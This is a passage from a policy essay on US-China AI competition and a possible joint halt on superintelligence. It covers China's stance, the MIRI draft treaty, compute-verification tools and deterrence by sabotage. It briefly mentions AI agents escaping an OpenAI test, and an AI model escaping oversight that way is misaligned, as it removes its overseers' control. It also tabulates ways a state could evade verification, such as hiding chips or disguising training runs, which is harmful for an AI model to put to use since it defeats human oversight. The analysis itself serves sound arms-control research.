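Relations over chips worsened in the meantime. Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen summit. Jensen Huang had also abruptly resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A consultant told Ng that both governments would rather build trust by starting with something easy, such as farm trade. If they do, talks on AI safety will have to wait.

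### How China answered the calls to slow down

Chinese officials have for years blamed American technology controls on a "Cold War mentality", and they responded to the slowdown debate in similar terms. On 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei's essay, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the sound governance of AI. In November a reporter asked Mao about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. Zeng (2026) reports in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* that she called AI the common wealth of humanity and said nobody should divide it along ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles.

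Experts whom Qi interviewed for Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Communist Party, went further than these official positions and claimed that both American camps want to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said American officials wanted to keep their country's dominance while the companies wanted to stop rivals from catching up. "No company will actually slow down," he added. Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi thought Americans expected others to treat them as they would treat others. He works for a research academy under the Commerce Ministry, which conducts the trade talks, so his view may be closer to the government's than Ma's or Li's.

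They have a point about Amodei, who asks for coordination with China and tighter chip controls in the same essay. Ma's prediction was too strong, since Anthropic later postponed training its next models. The charge also doesn't address the danger of AI. In the remarks Qi reports, neither Guo nor the experts said whether China would join a slowdown. Guo criticised how Americans argue for a slowdown but did not rule one out.

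Some senior Chinese scientists have publicly joined calls for limits on AI. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, the only scientist in China to have won the Turing Award, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, signed a statement with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. One of the red lines they proposed was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, which is stricter than Amodei's proposed waiting period.

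The heads of Chinese AI companies mostly talk about building more. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company was aiming for AGI and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, has the same goal. Alibaba's two most senior leaders make different claims, both of which help sell its cloud computing. Eddie Wu, the chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the final aim was superintelligence. Joe Tsai, the chairman, has said that whoever adopts AI fastest will win.

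### Whether China is racing now

A government or company is racing towards superintelligence if it prioritizes getting there first and accepts extra costs or dangers to do so. China's companies seem to fit that definition better than its government does.

Liang, Yang and Wu have stated their goals, and their companies are acting on them. Moonshot released K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in October. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. A White House memo in the spring of 2026 accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who wrote the memo, had also signed the plan for American dominance. Even so, companies content to stay a year behind would have little need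 to steal frontier AI.

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about using AI. Its targets are more than 70% penetration of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, with no target for building superintelligence. JPMorgan analysts, quoted by Qi, similarly thought that China was competing aggressively on cost, openness and distribution while America still led in capability.

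China's rules also slow its companies a little. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service able to influence opinion has had to assess the service's security and file the service with the authorities. The accompanying standard calls for tests with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, many of them about political and other forbidden content. In this respect China was stricter in 2026 than the United States, where companies could choose whether to give the government early access. American officials who warn that only American companies would have to wait for approval overlook these rules.

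The filing rules are weaker evidence of caution about superintelligence. They apply when a company offers a service to the public and exempt research and internal use, so they would not have covered a test like the one from which OpenAI's agents escaped. Regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so the review hardly limits releases. It mainly keeps chatbots from embarrassing the Party. The rules do show that Beijing has officials who examine models and the power to keep a product off the market, and it would need both for a slowdown.

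China's response to Nvidia's H200 chip is harder to reconcile with racing to build superintelligence. The US government opened the way for sales in January 2026, but Chinese officials told companies to buy the chip only when necessary. Later that month, they reportedly approved a first batch for a few large firms. A government that wanted superintelligence as soon as possible would have taken every chip on offer, since Chinese developers complain most about a shortage of computing power.

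Beijing probably had several motives for the H200 decision. It wants customers for Huawei, it suspects that American chips could contain back doors, and it may have hoped to bargain for better chips. None of these motives suggests that it fears superintelligence. The decision is evidence against a short race, but it is consistent with China preparing for a twenty-year contest, since a country doing that might well give up some speed now to stop depending on its rival.

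China's leading laboratories are racing to build more general AI. The state is pursuing AI adoption and independence from American suppliers, and the public evidence does not show that it has committed much to reaching superintelligence first. A secret programme is possible, but it would have to draw on the same short supply of chips.

### The race as a misunderstanding

Alvin Wang Graylin, who called the "if we slow down, China won't" argument a misunderstanding, used to run the China business of the Taiwanese electronics company HTC. In January 2025 he and Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, published an article in MIT Technology Review arguing that nobody could win an AI arms race between the United States and China. They wrote that American policymakers had assumed their advantage in chips would decide the contest, but Chinese models had nearly caught up despite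 the export controls. They also thought leading American labs had started talking about beating China partly to please the incoming Trump administration. They argued that both countries were neglecting dangers they shared, such as criminals with powerful models.

The argument has held up fairly well. K3 came closer to the frontier than any Chinese model before it, and the "AI Plus" targets fit the idea that Beijing is after something other than superintelligence. If so, American leaders are racing against a country that mostly has other goals, and their hurry gives China a reason to pursue superintelligence too. Both authors built careers on business with China, so they have an interest in good relations, much as Anthropic has an interest in a chip export ban.

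The best reply is that China's intentions matter less than what its companies could do. A government can change its priorities within months. Many observers trace the 2017 plan to the shock of the previous year, when the British company DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. If a frontier model showed that superintelligence was close and would be decisive, Beijing could direct chips and engineers to building it, and the laboratories to do the work already exist.

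The reply also applies if the main danger is loss of control, because a Chinese company could lose control of a copied model whether or not copying counts as racing. But the reply is weaker if America slows down, because China would then have less to copy.

### Whether China would slow if America did

How much China would slow down depends on how much of its progress comes from America. Call that share *f*. Some of it is distillation and some is published research. If America works at a fraction *s* of its normal speed, China's speed is

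(1 − *f*) + *f* × *s*,

and a slowdown of *T* months costs America

(1 − *f*) × (1 − *s*) × *T*

months of its lead. At *f* = 0 this is the loss if China carries on at full speed. At *f* = 1 China slows exactly as much as America, and the lead does not change. The table shows the result of a year at half speed for the low and high estimates of the present lead.

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on America | China's speed | Starting 3 months ahead | Starting 8 months ahead |
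|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3 months behind | 2 months ahead |
| A quarter | 87.5% | 1.5 months behind | 3.5 months ahead |
| Half | 75% | Level | 5 months ahead |
| Three quarters | 62.5% | 1.5 months ahead | 6.5 months ahead |

Nobody has measured *f*. Anthropic's complaints about distillation imply that it is large, so it is hard to cite them and also expect China to keep full speed without American models to copy. The formula is too favorable to America until Chinese labs have caught up with the models already on sale. The crackdown on distillation may soon allow a better estimate of *f*. If Chinese models fall up to nine months behind, as one forecast in November predicted, dependence on American outputs is probably part of the reason, though tighter chip controls would have contributed too.

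The formula does not account for the possibility that Beijing decides to speed up. An American slowdown would make China's 2017 goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 much easier to reach, and officials who had been content with adoption might see an opportunity. The critics of a unilateral pause have the better argument on this point. Xi's call for human control is a statement of principle, and no Chinese official has promised to match American restraint.

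The appeal of a joint slowdown to China depends on whether Beijing expects to fall further behind or catch up. Suppose China is three months behind and expects to be nine months behind in a year because it lacks chips. If both countries stopped for that year, the gap would stay at three months instead of growing to nine. If China instead expects to catch up within the year, the same agreement would keep it three months behind. The experts in Global Times are closer to the second case, since they think America wants to freeze the ranking because China is catching up. Effective chip controls might therefore make Beijing more willing to stop, although they also make it more suspicious of whoever proposes stopping.

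So the strong form of the first premise is probably false. China would be unlikely to keep up its full speed for long during an American pause, because some of that speed depends on American progress. China would still probably slow down less than America, which would endanger a three-month American lead but not an eight-month one.

### Whether China would keep a promise

The closest precedent is the September 2015 agreement between Xi and President Obama that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the hacking of companies to steal commercial secrets. The American security company FireEye reported the next year that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, before the agreement, and by 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China's hacking was well outside its terms. Relations had soured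 by then, and the agreement included no way to prove or punish a breach.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and fifteen other companies each promised to publish a safety framework and not to develop a model whose risks they could not keep within set limits. Zhipu missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing its framework. The French company Mistral missed it too, so this is better evidence about voluntary promises in general than about Chinese companies' promises.

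Beijing can ask the same thing about Washington. The American government tightened its chip restrictions within days of a friendly summit, and Trump, who dislikes guardrails, could abandon an agreement as quickly as he signed it. The two sides have given each other a small test by promising a November exchange and an incident channel, which require almost no effort to deliver. If they cannot publicly confirm that the exchange took place, or say who answers the incident channel, it will be hard to persuade either of them to stop a training run on the other's word.

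## Proposals for a joint halt, and whether one could be verified

Washington and Beijing have little reason to trust each other, so a joint halt would need checks that don't depend on trust. The fourth premise of the argument that a pause would help China is that no such agreement is possible, because the two governments would never agree to stop and neither could tell whether the other was cheating. Whether cheating could be detected is largely a technical question, and a few engineers are already testing possible methods.

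### Who has asked for a joint halt

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, launched a shorter statement on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that people can do so safely and keep it under control. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Companies could still build narrower tools for fields such as health and energy.

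Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did people who rarely agree about politics. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (Nolan, 2025) lists Trump's ally Steve Bannon alongside Mike Mullen, America's top military officer under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. The institute also published a poll in which 64% of American adults opposed developing superintelligence until it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the unregulated status quo. Its president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that doesn't follow, because someone can reject the status quo and want only ordinary regulation.

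The condition about scientific consensus would be very hard to meet. In the 2023 experiment that brought concerned experts and sceptics together, the two groups' risk estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150 after weeks of discussion. Russell said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures. But if scientists cannot agree on what is safe, the demand has the same effect as a ban. The signatories did not say who would judge whether the conditions had been met, or how anyone would verify China's compliance.

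Senator Bernie Sanders first asked only American companies to pause AI development. His letter of 10 August 2026 to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg quoted their companies' own promises to stop if their models became too dangerous (Sanders, 2026). On 3 September, he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and the United States would seek international agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere.

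On 20 September, Sanders (2026) urged Trump to negotiate a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence with Xi Jinping, and compared this to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's nuclear agreement in the 1980s. Such a treaty would bind China, but the pause in Sanders's bill would begin in America without waiting for China to agree. The objection that a pause would help China therefore applies to the bill but not to the treaty.

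Three days later, seventeen Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen asked Trump to consider a mutual pause with China. They also wanted the two governments to discuss technical ways of checking compliance, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). The senators did not think US safeguards should wait for Beijing.

### A draft treaty

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued for a halt, wrote out a full agreement in November 2025. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries with these rules:

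1. Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
2. Governments find the AI chips that already exist and count new ones as factories make them. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a monitored building.
3. Inspectors have continuous physical access to those buildings and check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones.
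4. Researchers may not work on making general-purpose AI more capable, or on anything that would make cheating easier.
5. Countries that break the rules or refuse to join face export controls, visa bans and sanctions. If those fail, coalition members can sabotage the project or stop it by other means.

During a joint halt, people could keep using today's models, and companies could still develop safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The halt could last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over many years.

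The limit of 10²⁴ operations is strict. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times that many to train. The MIRI team set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

The 16-chip rule fits this limit fairly well. If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, sixteen of them would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden group of chips could break the ban only slowly. But they would reach 10²² in a week, so inspectors would have to rely on people to report runs in the middle category.

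The MIRI team acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that governments could abuse their new powers to monitor chips and researchers. Sanctions might restrain a small country but would do much less to restrain the United States and China, which lead the coalition. If either cheated, the other's main threat would be to start training again.

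### What inspectors would have to check

Every other check depends on first finding the chips. New chips are easier to find because very few factories can make them, though America would need access to factories in China as well as Taiwan. Existing chips are harder to find. At the prices the MIRI team uses, the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro smuggling case would buy the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in roughly two weeks.

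The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of computing power abroad. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips in Thailand. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments would therefore need the cooperation of several others.

Large training sites are difficult to hide. Training with 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes about 11,600 H100s, which need around 16 megawatts if each chip and its cooling use 1.4 kilowatts. Satellites and infrared sensors have a reasonable chance of detecting a site drawing that much power. A run of 10²⁴ operations in the same time takes 116 chips and 0.16 megawatts, and would fit in an ordinary office building. Intelligence agencies would therefore have to depend more on informants and purchase records to enforce a stricter limit on training compute.

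Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing without learning the owner's commercial or military secrets. IFP describes four tools for this:

- Meters in a data centre record signals such as power use, which suggest what kind of work is going on.
- Security features inside a chip let its owner prove certain facts about how it is used.
- Spot checks repeat a small part of the work to see whether it matches what the owner declared.
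- A trusted AI system examines confidential records, reports only whether anyone broke the agreement, and then has its memory erased.

Spot checks are attractive because a small sample can reveal a lot. The owner first declares every job that the chips ran, and devices on the network cables keep a fingerprint of the data going in and out. An inspector then picks jobs at random, runs them again on a trusted computer and compares the results. If a share *q* of the jobs were falsely declared and the inspector repeats *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

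1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

If 1% of the jobs were false, 300 checks would expose the owner 95% of the time. The calculation covers only chips that the inspector knows about, and it assumes that nobody can tamper with the network devices.

None of the four tools is ready. IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, and calls even that count optimistic. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two early trials. Amodo is building a spot-check system on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the tools and publishes the results, including the failures. Both firms have an interest in persuading governments that verification can work.

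Amodo gives no date for a finished system, and IFP leaves the timetable to a consortium of government and industry that it wants the US government to help set up. Moving from one rack to a data centre with tens of thousands of chips and an owner who may be trying to cheat will probably take years. The AI inspector has a further problem because both sides would have to trust it, and doubts about trusting AI are the reason for the agreement.

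Even a perfect record of what the chips did would need interpreting, because useful and dangerous work can look alike. In reinforcement learning, the stage of training that follows pretraining, a model writes huge numbers of answers and learns from the ones that score well. Much of the computing this takes is the same as the computing used to answer customers. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to separate work that makes AI more capable from safety research and product development. They would rather count some harmless work as dangerous than let companies escape a limit by relabelling what they do. They note that the simplest rule companies couldn't evade would count everything an AI company does.

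A complete halt is easier to check than a slowdown, because an inspector can see that a data centre is switched off but has to understand the work in detail to confirm that it is proceeding at an agreed speed. IFP says that a reliable agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres, and warns that without better tools "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

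Secret research is the hardest thing to detect. The MIRI team would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That estimate is less reassuring now than it was in 2025 because AI agents do a growing share of the research at leading companies. A government could continue a project with fewer scientists, leaving fewer people who could be interviewed or become whistleblowers.

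| What inspectors need to know | What they could use today | What engineers are developing | How a country could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Factory records, satellites, informants | Chips that report their location | Smuggle chips or hide old ones |
| What the chips are doing | Inspectors on site, total power use | Detailed meters, secure chips, spot checks, AI inspectors | Disguise training as customer use |
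| Whether research continues | Interviews, whistleblowers, spies | Checks that permitted runs use only approved methods | Run small experiments, use AI agents |

Combining several verification methods helps, but less than it might seem, because they can all fail for the same reason. If four methods each had an even chance of exposing a violation, and they failed independently, there would be a 94% chance that at least one worked. But meters, secure chips and spot checks all fail if the chips are in an undeclared building.

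### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Sanders, the senators and the people who build verification tools all appeal to nuclear arms control. The comparison does show that enemies can check on each other. The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 banned a class of missiles, and inspectors from each country watched the other destroy them. Governments also funded the science needed for verification. IFP cites Project Vela, an American research programme for detecting nuclear tests, which helped check that the Soviet Union was keeping the 1963 test ban.

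Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are expensive and can be made in only a few factories. A large AI data centre also needs so much power that it is visible from above.

Unlike uranium, a trained model can be copied, and it fits on a few storage devices. If one side secretly finishes a forbidden model, inspectors can't confirm that every copy is gone, so the MIRI team wants to stop such models before anyone trains them. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which would take much more intrusive inspections.

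Medium-range missiles also had no civilian use, so destroying them did little harm to either economy. Companies use AI chips for web services, science and ordinary business, and would want to keep most of them running. But a country that kept its chips could break the agreement quickly. The MIRI team considered having governments destroy the chips, since a country that cheated might then need a decade to rebuild. The team decided against this so that people could keep using existing AI.

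*The Perils of Pausing AI*, an August 2026 opinion article in the Washington Free Beacon, uses the nuclear record to argue against any AI treaty. It notes that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and it credits American military protection more than the treaty with stopping others. The count is weaker evidence against a treaty than it looks, because three of the four countries, India, Israel and Pakistan, never joined. The fourth, North Korea, joined but announced its withdrawal before testing a bomb.

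One defector among roughly 190 members is a good record for a nuclear treaty, but might not be good enough for AI. The world has survived North Korea's bomb, but if the MIRI team is right that a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, one successful cheat would be too many. The people most worried about losing control of AI therefore need the strongest verification, while those who mainly want a year or two for safety research can accept some risk of cheating.

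### Why a compute limit weakens

The MIRI draft sets its limit in operations rather than abilities. Researchers keep finding methods that produce a more capable model from the same number of operations, so a fixed limit allows more capable models every year.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. SB 1047 used the same threshold in 2024, when it seemed far beyond any existing model. A treaty signed in January 2026 that capped training at 10²⁶ operations would have allowed most of that year's Claude models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use this threshold, so some very capable models may fall outside their main duties.

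Kaplan added that outsiders' estimates of how much compute companies use have typically been too high. If independent analysts misjudge American companies that publish a lot about their models, a foreign intelligence agency could easily misjudge a secret project.

How fast a limit weakens depends on how quickly methods improve. The MIRI team used an estimate that the operations needed for a given ability fall threefold each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold, and IFP thinks it may be tenfold or more. If the gain is *g* times a year, a run at a limit *L* matches what a larger run *C* could do when the treaty began after

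log(*C*/*L*) / log(*g*) years.

The table applies this to MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations and shows how large a training run would have been needed at the start to produce an equally capable model.

| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years | Years until it equals 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 6 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 |
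| 10 times | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 2.0 |

The 16-chip rule also weakens, because at a tenfold annual gain one chip could do the work of sixteen after about 14 months. Eventually inspectors would have to watch ordinary computers, which the MIRI team considers impractical and wrong. Progress can also come in jumps. The team cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of seven on its own.

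These rates come from years when companies were free to run huge experiments, and they would fall under a treaty. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a limit on compute would also slow the search for better methods. If the limit and the research ban together cut the yearly gain to 1.5 times, the MIRI limit would take more than eleven years to weaken a hundredfold. A long halt therefore depends on the research ban, which is the rule many scientists would find most objectionable and inspectors are least able to enforce.

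Governments could instead lower the limit every year. But as chips get cheaper, more businesses would want to train models above it. Epoch AI found that regulators who use a fixed compute threshold will have to either deal with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Lawmakers would therefore face commercial pressure to raise the limit even when safety required lowering it.

Another approach is to measure the model itself. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A company would not pass each limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Better methods lower the loss just as more chips do, so such a limit does not weaken as methods improve.

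*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that, on its measure, the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. If the limits were 0.05 apart, a company would have reached a new one about every two years at the old rate, and would reach one every four months at the new rate. Its safety researchers would have to pass a test much more often when progress was fastest.

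Kaplan shared Anthropic's loss data in reply, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its model more capable. Treaty inspectors would also need access to each side's unfinished models and a way to be sure that there were no others. Pachocki and Kaplan both work for companies that want to keep training, and a limit that each company applies to itself suits them better than a halt.

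With intrusive inspections, each government could be fairly confident for a year or two that the other was not doing large training runs in its big data centres. Amodei thinks a pause of about that length would greatly reduce the danger. The claim that nobody could check an agreement is therefore too strong for a short pause, though for now it is right for a halt of several decades.

### Deterrence instead of trust

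Countries could also rely on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a country close to dominating others through AI should expect them to sabotage its project. Rivals might begin with spies and covert cyberattacks on a training run, then attack the data centre's power supply, and finally bomb the data centre itself. Data centres are easier to damage than to defend, so each country would expect a bid for dominance to fail and would not attempt one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

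Schmidt, who said in 2023 that a six-month pause would benefit China, has invested in AI and defence companies. Wang was then running Scale AI, which sold training data to AI developers and worked for the American military.

Their proposal needs no treaty or inspectors, which is an advantage while the two governments distrust each other. The main criticism is that nobody knows where the line is or could be sure when a rival had crossed it. A nuclear attack is obvious, but a breakthrough in training methods might happen inside an existing data centre with no change visible by satellite. Kaplan's evidence strengthens this criticism, since companies can advance the frontier without unusually large training runs.

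Nuclear deterrence also differs from sabotage because it threatens retaliation after an attack, so a government can wait until it is certain it has been attacked. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, on incomplete intelligence, and against a country with nuclear weapons. A government that acts too early may start a war over a harmless project, and one that waits too long loses its chance to stop the rival. A strike would also leave the researchers' knowledge and any copies of the model intact, so it might delay the project by only months.

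Better verification would also make a government less likely to attack because of a false alarm, since it could see what its rival's data centres were doing. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to track foreign computing power to support future agreements, and the same information would make threats less dangerous if no agreement were reached.

### The case against any pause

Some critics would oppose a pause even if both countries kept to it. The Free Beacon article argues that it is too late to keep powerful hacking tools from spreading, because Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites. It concludes that no sensible leader would give up advanced tools for cyber defence.

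Under a pause of the kind MIRI proposes, defenders and attackers could keep using existing models, but neither would get better ones. Defenders would also have time to repair old software. But people will find new ways to use existing models for attacks, and defenders could not train a better model to respond. The article also treats a bill for a moratorium on American data centres as "unilateral disarmament", which is a fair objection to that bill but not to a pause that binds China.

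IFP objects that slower AI progress could delay economic growth and cures for diseases. It would rather have governments decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous, and act only if a company reaches that point. The company would then move chips and staff to safety research or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. If the danger never appears, this plan would delay much less progress than a pause. But it depends on noticing the danger in time, and the MIRI team doubts that anyone can, because researchers have no reliable way to predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability.

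A long halt would also give governments new power over computing and research. The MIRI team replies that the present course could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence, which would be worse for freedom. That reply is strong if superintelligence is close and controllable. If it is decades away, governments would acquire those powers long before they needed to use them, and China has no independent courts to limit them.

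### Whether the two governments would agree

*Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported before the September summit that experts expected no deal and that both leaders seemed uninterested. As the experts predicted, the presidents agreed only to a dialogue and an incident channel. The MIRI team also accepts that neither country is worried enough to sign its proposed treaty.

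Political willingness to agree to a halt could change faster than the technology for verifying one. Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983 and signed the missile treaty with Gorbachev less than five years later. An incident much worse than the one at Hugging Face might persuade both governments to agree within weeks, and they would then have to use whatever verification tools existed. If engineers had not finished the more precise tools, the governments would have to choose between shutting down data centres and relying on promises.

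The MIRI team suggests starting with transparency and small confidence-building steps. IFP wants American and Chinese officials to use their new dialogue to discuss which verification tools each side would accept, and in what circumstances. It estimates that an ideal group of chips for developing and testing the tools would cost tens of millions of dollars. Either government could pay for that now without agreeing to slow AI development.
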